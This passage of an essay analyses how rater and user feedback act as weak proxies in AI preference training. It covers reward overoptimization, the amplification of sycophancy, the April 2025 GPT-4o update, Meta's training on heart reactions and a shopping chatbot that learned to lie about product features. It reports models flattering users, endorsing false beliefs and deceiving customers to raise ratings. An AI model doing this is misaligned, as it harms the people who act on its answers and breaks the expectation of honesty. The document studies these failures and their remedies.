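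However, users have to recognize harm for their ratings to reflect it. Users who adopted false beliefs during a conversation, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret.

These comparisons are limited because each click applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People seeking relationship advice might also simply be more generous raters than people fixing code, though the researchers found consistent patterns across subjects.

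Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, kept the 360 most likely to produce them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used the preference model to pick the best response from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering responses barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it should have risen if the model's scores had matched the users' ratings.

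This is weak evidence that a carefully trained preference model is a better guide than raw clicks. The prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes classified very similar responses differently, which could have hidden a small trend. The preference model's neutrality may also come as much from AI judges' labels as from people's. A neutral model doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that reliably detected disempowering responses would have made them less common.

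The evidence about trainees therefore applies more to users' clicks than to trained raters' labels. Like a trainee filling in a feedback form, a user who clicks thumbs-up is rating their own experience, usually with nothing to compare it to, and may rate it highly because it was pleasant. Trained raters avoid some of these problems, so we shouldn't assume that their labels track outcomes as poorly as trainees' enjoyment does.

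The studies of plans and customer service still give premise 2 some support for paid raters. Their participants judged something they had only read, as paid raters usually do, and did little better than chance. Professional raters working from a company's guidelines might do better, but none of these studies tested such raters or tracked what happened to people who used the responses they labeled. When rating advice on a divorce, trained raters can probably filter out some of the flattery that users reward, but they are in no better position than the user to know whether the marriage should have ended.

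## What happens when a weak indicator becomes the training target

A course rating usually affects a few decisions a year, such as whether to invite an instructor back, whereas preference labels affect how an assistant answers every user. If the labels are slightly biased, training can turn that bias into a consistent pattern in the assistant's answers. The size of the effect depends on how strongly the company selects for high scores and what other traits high-scoring answers tend to have.

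### Choosing the best of sixteen

The simplest way to select is to draw several responses and keep the top-scoring one, which researchers call best-of-N sampling. Suppose a company draws 16 responses to a question about back pain and keeps the one that raters like most. Suppose also that ratings and outcomes are jointly normal, so that each follows a bell curve and a straight line describes the relationship between them. If their correlation is $r$, the expected gain in the outcome, in standard deviations, is

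$$\text{gain} = r \times \mathrm{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_{16})\big] \approx 1.77\,r$$

where the $Z$s are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The highest of 16 draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the outcome rises by $r$ for each standard deviation that the rating rises.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Best of 16 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .07 | Trainees' liking of a course and transfer | 0.12 | 0.23 |
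| .18 | Trainees' utility judgments and transfer | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| .43 | Cohen's 1981 estimate for teachers' ratings and student achievement | 0.76 | 1.39 |

These correlations only illustrate the arithmetic. They come from trainees and teachers, and nobody should read them as estimates for AI labels.

Even the weakest correlation produces a gain of 0.12 standard deviations, which would move a response from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. But the rating rises by 1.77 standard deviations, so a company that judged its progress by ratings would overestimate the improvement by a factor of 14. Drawing 1,000 responses instead of 16 takes over 60 times as much computation and less than doubles the gain.

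Training against a reward model seems to follow similar arithmetic. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then used the small models to pick from up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that no method can gain more than

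$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of labeled comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL divergence of at most $\ln 16 - 15/16 \approx 1.84$, so even perfect labels could not raise quality by more than 1.92 standard deviations.

Extra labels also bring diminishing returns. In the experiments, the best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. The large reward model measured all of these gains. If its choices are only weakly related to what helps people, most of the gain does not reach users.

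### When higher scores bring worse outcomes

The gain turns negative when whatever raises ratings also harms the outcome. The simplest case is a negative correlation between the two. Carrell and West found a correlation of −.31 between professors' ratings and their students' later results. At that correlation, the later results of students taught by the top-rated of 16 professors would be worse than average by about 0.55 standard deviations.

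A positive correlation doesn't guarantee a gain either. Suppose pieces of advice differ in how sound they are ($a$) and how warm they are ($w$), that the two are independent, and that each follows a standard bell curve. Raters like both equally, so the rating is $a + w$. For the person who takes the advice, soundness always helps, but warmth is best in moderation. A very cold response puts them off, and a gushing one hides the warning they needed to hear. Let the outcome be

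$$Y = a - \tfrac{1}{2}w^2$$

Among the model's ordinary responses, ratings and outcomes then correlate at .58, which is better than anything the trainees managed. Selecting the top-rated response has these effects, in standard deviations:

| Responses drawn | Rise in rating | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | +0.48 |
| 16 | 1.77 | +0.53 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +0.33 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −0.09 |

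The highest-rated of a few responses is usually sound and fairly warm. The highest-rated of a thousand has to be extreme in both, and the harm from excess warmth grows with the square of the excess, while the benefit of soundness grows only in proportion. I made up the numbers, but the problem is general. A company that compared ratings with outcomes on ordinary responses would find a reassuring correlation of .58 and have no warning of what happens when it selects for extreme ratings.

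### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of it in language models. Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the standard of true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized language models against the smaller reward models. They then scored the results with both the smaller reward models and the gold model.

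The small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the early improvement and $\beta$ the later decline. (This $\beta$ is not the optimization pressure in the RLHF objective.) Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data from up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

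Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from responses unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in every labeled pair, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary random error can't explain the decline. If the small model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, responses with higher scores would always have higher gold scores on average, though the difference would be smaller than it appeared.

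Lambert writes in *Lecture 9* that "optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it." This is a sensible rule of thumb but too strong as a general law, because under purely normal noise the gains shrink without ever reversing. Whether they reverse depends on what lies at the extremes, which developers usually can't tell in advance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and correcting for length did not fix the problem. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features. Over the second half of training, that reward averaged 1.02 while the true reward averaged 0.03. The researchers chose a poor reward on purpose, so the result illustrates selection on an indicator that has almost no correlation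 with the true reward. It doesn't show how often companies make this mistake by accident.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made people approve a model's answers more often without making the answers more correct, but that finding now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the reading task's stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward model was not given the stories at all. A model trained under those conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its score only by sounding convincing.

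When Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the experiment with the full stories, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They also used a newer model and made other changes, and they did not repeat the part with human judges. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but point out that the known cases in real products came from feedback by users rather than paid annotators.

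### How a small bias toward agreement grows

Sycophancy is a good test case, because raters may prefer agreement only slightly and still get a model that agrees most of the time. Shapira and colleagues proved a formula for how much training changes any behavior. Let $g$ be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used earlier for the RLHF objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta R}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

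The left side is the change in how often the model shows the behavior. The right side is the covariance between the behavior and the exponential of the reward among the starting model's responses, divided by the average of that exponential. The behavior becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If the optimization pressure $\beta$ is low, the covariance is positive when responses with the behavior have a higher average reward than responses without it.

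For example, suppose a user believes that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, which is false. The starting model endorses the belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the endorsement 60–40. As in the earlier 60–40 example, that gives the endorsement a reward advantage of $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. If corrections score zero and $\beta = 1$, then $e^{\beta R}$ is 1.5 for endorsements and 1 for corrections, so its average is $0.3 \times 1.5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 1.15$. For a yes-or-no behavior, the covariance is the product of the two shares and the difference between the two groups' averages:

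$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7 \times (1.5 - 1)}{1.15} \approx 0.09$$

So endorsement rises from 30 to about 39 percent. At $\beta = 5$, the factor of 1.5 becomes $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$ and endorsement reaches 76.5 percent, which means the trained model endorses the false belief more consistently than the raters preferred it.

If raters had instead preferred the correction 60–40, the same pressure would have reduced endorsement to about 5 percent at $\beta = 5$. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the starting model is already sure of its answer, though strong pressure can still make a rare behavior noticeable. For example, with raters favoring endorsement as before, a model that initially endorses the belief 1 percent of the time would do so about 7 percent of the time at $\beta = 5$.

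A few outstanding responses can even reverse the effect of pressure on endorsement. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while a tenth of the corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. The average correction scores only 0.3, so light pressure ($\beta = 0.5$) raises endorsement from 30 to 34 percent. At $\beta = 2$, the excellent corrections dominate and endorsement drops to 7 percent. More pressure therefore isn't always worse, provided the reward model gives excellent corrections high scores.

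Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with the user above factual accuracy. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with the reward models. The responses that went along with the user had a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

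The reward usually favored the facts, but a company can't assume the good cases will offset the bad ones, because they involve different questions and users. The reward models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The instructions that produced the two groups of responses may have given them different styles, so some of the measured preference for agreement could be a preference for an encouraging tone.

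Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta R}$ for endorsements and corrections. In the muscle example $\lambda$ is $\ln 1.5$, which exactly removes the raters' bias and leaves endorsement at 30 percent. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy that the model started with.

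They did not test this correction, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. Endorsement is hard to detect reliably because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a response can endorse that belief by omission. The detector is therefore another proxy, and strong training may exploit its mistakes too.

Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that agrees with it. This conjecture is another reason to be more careful with users' clicks than with paid raters' labels.

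### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked good by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

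Results before release were mostly good. OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problems, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test before release measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the model.

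The company finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In one exchange that Lambert quotes, a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model called this "incredibly powerful." OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

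The user test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will usually do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it gives better advice. The expert testers' opinions were also reactions, but they came from people who knew how the model was supposed to behave and had no personal stake in whether it praised them.

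We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the damage came from the clicks, because the company made several changes at once, published no measurements, and called the account an early assessment. It also said the signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release even when users like the model.

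### Meta's training on "love" reactions

Meta has published the kind of numbers missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They combined this reward with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model. The heart reward had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the other two weights stayed fixed. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

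| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes show how training on a real correlation can produce unwanted behavior. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Saying goodbye doesn't make a conversation pleasant, but the algorithm couldn't distinguish correlation from cause. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, and one of the trained models answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

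Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated .95 with the change in love reactions. But Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. A company could therefore predict its users' reactions very accurately and still learn very little about whether the answers were true.

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.25 in helpfulness score means that raters would prefer the version trained without hearts to the one with the highest weight about 56 percent of the time. They would prefer it to the version with a weight of 0.1 about 52 percent of the time. The paper describes the score as falling by 4 and 16 percent, but those percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary.

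The loss was a modest drop in annotators' predicted approval. Han and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was worse off, but they found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. Continued use matters to Meta, but the people who gave more hearts may have liked the chatbot more to begin with.

The experiment also shows that selection can have an effect even when it looks weak. At each step, the algorithm chose among only four responses, and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. But training ran for about 10,000 steps, and the small changes accumulated.

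### Limits, mixed rewards and fresh labels

Developers can contain these problems by limiting how far the model moves from its starting point, combining several rewards, and collecting new labels as the model changes. But none of these methods shows whether the labels reflect what helps people.

Lambert calls the KL penalty the main lever in practice, and it does limit the damage. When the outcome is normally distributed, the inequality behind Aouad and colleagues' result implies that a model with a KL divergence of $K$ can't make the average outcome better or worse by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is 0.2 standard deviations at $K = 0.02$. A developer who wants large benefits therefore has to accept the possibility of large harm.

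A limit on how far the model moves also has to be set in the right place. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early. The model didn't move as far, but at any given distance its gold score was no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They could see where the gold score peaked because they had a gold model, whereas a company that has only the reward model sees a score that keeps rising.

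Mixing rewards can remove a bias if the other rewards are strong enough. Suppose that in the muscle example the company adds a reward for accuracy that favors corrections by 0.3. The advantage of endorsement shrinks from 0.41 to 0.11, and at $\beta = 5$ endorsement rises to 42 percent instead of 76.5. If the accuracy reward favored corrections by more than 0.41, endorsement would become less common than it was before training. But OpenAI and Meta both combined several rewards, and both had problems when they gave users' reactions too much weight. Meta found no obvious problems at the lower weight, so adjusting the weights can work when someone checks for side effects.

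Fresh labels correct a different kind of error. Training shifts the model's responses away from those that raters have seen, and new labels let the reward model learn from the new responses. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score, where $\beta$ is again the decline in their formula. By this estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from their work that retraining slows overoptimization but brings diminishing gains.

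New labels can't correct the raters' own errors. If raters still prefer the endorsement 60–40, the new reward model will learn the same advantage of 0.41, and more labels will only make that estimate more precise. Gao and colleagues described this as the main limitation of their study. They measured the gap between reward models and labels, which doesn't include the further gap between labels and what people really want. Asking raters different questions, or asking them later, might narrow this second gap, and the next section examines the evidence.

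Preference training has improved skills that developers can test, which is the best argument against too much pessimism. Lambert reports that the preference stage of Tülu 3, a set of open models with a published training recipe, improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and also made the models chattier. Other open models showed similar gains. Imperfect preferences can still be a useful training signal, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

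But these developers could tell that the skills had improved because they tested them separately. The developers of Olmo 3, another open model, had versions that an AI judge scored higher on chat quality, but released one that did better at mathematics, coding and reasoning. By contrast, when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered a special version in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. That version's long, enthusiastic, emoji-filled responses took it to second place, but the version Meta released ranked far lower.

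## Asking better questions and asking later

A training department or an AI company can ask people about something other than what they liked, prepare them to judge it, or wait to ask until they know how things turned out. These remedies still rely on opinions, but the opinions may be better.

### From liking a course to using it

Trainees' judgments of usefulness predict what they do at work slightly better than their enjoyment does, and Alliger and colleagues offer two explanations. One draws on Ajzen and Fishbein's 1977 review of attitude studies, which found that an attitude predicts behavior better when both concern the same action and the same target. For example, someone's opinion of swimming on Tuesday is a better guide to whether they will swim that day than their opinion of exercise is. Similarly, "I can use this in my job" is closer to the behavior an employer cares about than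 "I liked the course."

The other explanation is that trainees take their workplace into account. A test can show that a machine operator knows how to cut the power before clearing a jam, but only the operator knows that the padlock for the switch is in a supervisor's locked office.

If trainees' knowledge of the workplace matters, an evaluator should learn more from a skill test and a utility judgment together than from either alone. For two measures that correlate $r_1$ and $r_2$ with transfer and $r_{12}$ with each other, the combined correlation is

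$$R = \sqrt{\frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2r_1r_2r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}}$$

In Alliger and colleagues' averages, utility judgments and demonstrated skill each correlate .18 with transfer but only .03 with each other, so their multiple correlation with transfer ($R$) is about .25. Combining utility judgments with a written test gives only .19. The averages come from different and sometimes very few studies, so the .25 is a reason to try the combination but shouldn't be taken as a forecast of how well it would work.

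Paid AI raters lack this kind of knowledge about the person who wrote the prompt. If this knowledge is what makes utility judgments better, companies should ask users for those judgments.

### Rewriting the question

Course forms have already moved in this direction. Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018) counts relevance to the job as part of reaction, and Jim Kirkpatrick's *The New World Level 1 Reaction Sheets* (2016) suggests statements such as "I will be able to immediately apply what I learned." It also suggests "My learning was enhanced by the knowledge of the facilitator," which is harder to defend because trainees have to estimate how much they learned and then work out what caused it, and people do both badly.

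A better question names an action and a situation. The same change works for instructions for rating AI responses. Suppose a user wants to write to a sister who owes them money, and a rater compares two drafts.

| What people judge | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| A course on clearing jams | How satisfied were you with today's course? | When a machine on your line next jams, will you cut the power before clearing it? What might stop you? |
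| Two drafts of a message | Which response do you prefer? | Suppose the user sends this tonight. Which draft is more likely to get the money back without starting a fight? Why? |

An operator who answers "the padlock is locked away" has identified a problem the factory can fix, even if the answers as a whole predict very little. The better question also gives a rater who enjoyed a sarcastic draft a reason to imagine the sister reading it. But the rater still has to guess how she would react, and the company has had to decide for the user that keeping the peace matters.

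### Asking students what their teachers do

Students can also describe a teacher's behavior without giving an overall verdict. The largest body of evidence on such descriptions comes from the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which published its initial findings in 2010 in the Gates Foundation's *Learning about Teaching*. Nearly 3,000 teachers in six American school districts volunteered. The researchers, who said they did not want a "popularity contest," had the teachers' students complete Tripod, a survey based on work by Ronald Ferguson of Harvard. Students said how far they agreed with statements such as "My teacher explains difficult things clearly," grouped under seven headings: care, control, clarify, challenge, captivate, confer and consolidate.

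The researchers compared the survey answers with each teacher's value added, after allowing for students' earlier test scores and backgrounds. An unusually well-behaved class might raise both the survey results and the test scores, so they also compared the survey results from one class with the same teacher's value added in another class. For mathematics in grades 4 to 8, this correlation was .22, or .43 after correcting for the instability of both measures. On a harder test of mathematical reasoning, the figures were .11 and .30.

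Rothstein (2011), in *Review of Learning About Teaching*, objected that schools have to make decisions using the survey results they actually have, so the relevant correlation is about .2. Camburn (2012), in *Review of Asking Students About Teaching*, noted that even the highest corrected figures account for less than a quarter of the variation. Camburn thought this was too little to justify the claim in a later MET brief that students "know an effective classroom when they experience one."

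For a principal who wants to know which teachers consistently raise scores, the best figure lies between .22 and .43. Instability in the survey should count against it, because the principal has to use the survey as it is. Instability in the test scores should not, because that is a flaw in the yardstick. Value added in two classes of the same teacher correlated .381, so removing only that instability gives

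$$\frac{.218}{\sqrt{.381}} \approx .35$$

Given the project's estimate of how much teachers differ, a teacher rated one standard deviation higher would raise students' math scores by about .05 standard deviations. The equivalent figure for calculus professors at the Air Force Academy was .02.

Some of that .35 may reflect the students a teacher usually gets. As Rothstein pointed out, someone who teaches only honors classes will do well on "My classmates behave the way my teacher wants them to" without being good at managing a class. Rothstein also found that the survey added little or nothing to predictions based on a teacher's past value added, though it could still be useful where a school has no test scores. Also, nobody's job depended on these answers. If surveys affected pay, teachers would have the same reason to court good ratings as university lecturers do, and some teenagers might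 use the surveys to punish a teacher.

Specific wording also seems to help only a little. Ratings under the captivate heading, which includes statements close to liking, such as "School work is interesting", correlated .20 with value added in another class. The correlations were .24 for clarify, .22 for challenge, .17 for control and .16 for care. Students' descriptions of clear explanations therefore predicted test gains only a little better than their reports of interest and enjoyment.

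The best questions also depend on the outcome a school wants. According to a brief from AYPF (2013), an American education policy forum, the strongest predictors of test gains across years of Tripod data were control, challenge and clarify, while the strongest predictors of interest in lifelong learning were care, captivate, confer and consolidate. A school that kept only the questions that best predict test gains would drop the ones that best predict interest in learning.

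### Rewording and training in a driving game

Rewording a question can change the labels people give, though not always as intended. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal. The participants then compared pairs of short routes.

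One way to compare routes is to add up the points each one has earned so far. Another is to work out how much each move cost compared with the best available move. Researchers call this cost regret:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the best score still achievable from the vehicle's position $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the best score still achievable if it makes the move $a_t$. A vehicle that heads straight for the goal has less regret than one that collects coins while driving away from it, even though the coin collector may have more points so far and the clip may end before the first vehicle reaches the goal. Similarly, a course can give people a pleasant day but leave them badly prepared for the job.

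Nine people answered each version of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" had a small but statistically significant effect, moving people's choices toward the points earned so far. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly toward regret, but not significantly. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, neither of two new wordings had a significant effect in the intended direction, and one significantly shifted people toward a way of judging that the researchers weren't aiming for. A company that rewrites its rating instructions should therefore check how the new wording affects ratings.

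Training had a clearer effect. Ten people learned to calculate the points earned so far and ten learned to calculate regret. They practiced with feedback and then judged 50 pairs of routes. Both groups followed their assigned method significantly more closely than an untrained group did.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with people judging routes in an unfamiliar spaceship game, the training in adding up points carried over, but the training in regret did not. They suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and the regret group did report more trouble focusing. The regret training also had less room to help, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

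So people may look ahead without special training when they understand the situation. But these players knew the exact scoring rules and could see the goal on the map, while someone judging advice about a divorce has no comparable information. Following a method more closely also did not guarantee a better result. Reward models that learned from people trained to add up points performed worse than those that learned from untrained people.

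### Teaching raters what good tutoring looks like

Instructions can also give raters knowledge they would not get from reading a response. For example, a stuck student may prefer a tutor who reveals the answer, and a rater may agree. But the Turkish experiment with math chatbots gives a company some reason to tell raters to favor guidance instead.

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) built reward models on this principle. Four annotators compared tutors' replies to students who had made mistakes, then discussed their choices and agreed on a ranked list of what matters. Factual accuracy came first, followed by identifying the mistake, guiding the student step by step, addressing the underlying misunderstanding, not giving away the final answer, and clarity. A tutor may still reveal the solution if guidance has already failed.

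In one conversation, a student calculated 6 times 9 + 2 as 99. One tutor explained that multiplication comes before addition. Another wrote, "Great try! What was your first step?" A scoring formula based on existing labels gave the explanation the full 4.55 points and the question 3.30. The annotators preferred the question because it left the student to find the mistake.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite tutors' replies to make them better or worse in one respect at a time. They trained small reward models on the resulting pairs along with pairs ranked by the formula. The best models agreed with the annotators on 74 percent of 414 pairs, compared with 64 to 69 percent for three larger existing reward models. Clear criteria can therefore help a small model learn a particular idea of good teaching.

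The study did not test whether that idea helps students. The annotators had degrees in computer science or language processing, and Petukhova and Kochmar acknowledge that teachers or students might rank the criteria differently. The annotators agreed substantially (.72, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they could all be wrong about when a hint becomes frustrating.

### Asking again after three months

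Instructions can't help raters know what hasn't happened yet. Alliger and colleagues suggested asking trainees about usefulness one, three or six months after a course, when they know whether they have used it. They also suggested asking supervisors. Questions about enjoyment can stay on the last-day form. An operator back at the factory could report from memory how many jams they have cleared since the course, and how many times they cut the power first, instead of predicting how useful the course will be.

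An AI company could later send users a similar question, but it may have replaced the model by the time they answer. Users may also have forgotten what the assistant told them, though the company could show them the conversation again.

Many people will not reply at all. Suppose a share $p$ of users benefited from the advice, and that users who benefited reply with probability $a$ and the others with probability $b$. Among the replies, the odds of a good outcome are

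$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

If half of the users benefited and were three times as likely to reply as the other half, 75 percent of the replies would report a good outcome. This bias would not change which of two assistants looks better, as long as the ratio of reply rates, $a/b$, is the same for both. It could change the ranking if one assistant was so blunt that people stopped using it even after it had helped them.

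It is also hard to know how much credit the advice deserves. Someone who follows an assistant's advice and gets a raise might have got it anyway. Bad advice can also turn out well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where buying a ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins. An assistant that recommended a winning ticket would get an excellent delayed rating.

Random assignment and large samples reduce this problem. Suppose one version of an assistant raises the share of good outcomes from 50 to 55 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 1,560 users to reply for each version, which means asking 15,600 users per version if one in ten replies. A large company could do this to compare two models, but not to label every pair of responses.

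### Simulating the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to get the benefits of hindsight without waiting for real outcomes. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, an AI model predicts what happens after someone acts on the advice, and the rater sees the predicted outcome before giving a label.

The method rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation. In slightly simplified notation,

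$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U$ is the benefit the customer can expect, which depends on $s$ and also on $z$, because $z$ affects what they buy. Foresight value averages over $b$, the customer's beliefs, which the chatbot can influence. Hindsight value averages over $P$, the predictions of a separate "world model" that isn't given the conversation.

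Suppose a customer gets a value of 1 from buying a television with 8K, −1 from buying one without it, and 0 from buying nothing. No television in the shop has 8K, but the chatbot says that one does, and the customer is 95 percent sure it is telling the truth. The foresight value of the lie is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$, and its hindsight value is −1. If the chatbot answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, so both values are 0. Lying therefore earns the chatbot more reward than honesty when it is trained on immediate ratings, but less when it is trained on hindsight.

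Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop. Each customer had a requirement and could choose among three products or leave. The chatbot could see the product details, but the customer had to ask about them. The researchers scored each decision as follows:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product is suitable} \end{cases}$$

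If suitable televisions cost \$1,438 and \$1,860, for example, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one scores about 0.77.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model Meta released in 2024, supplied all the training labels in place of people. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task. Some labels were given right after the conversation, and others after the simulated customer had learned whether the purchase met the requirement, a setup the researchers call partial hindsight.

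With immediate labels, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. One version of the chatbot, built on the small model Llama-2-7B, ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71. Customers would have done better on average by leaving the shop without buying anything. Since no decision can have a utility below −1, at least 71 percent of them must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

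Satisfaction was lower with partial hindsight, at 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. When the much smaller Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes, utility was still positive, at 0.12. Simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern. The hindsight-trained model was also somewhat more accurate on standard tests for made-up information, though its training had covered only shopping.

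### The shopping test with people

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to shop with a chatbot built on Llama-3-8B. Half got a version trained on immediate labels, and the other half got one trained on partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated their satisfaction, and buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

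| | Trained on immediate labels | Trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

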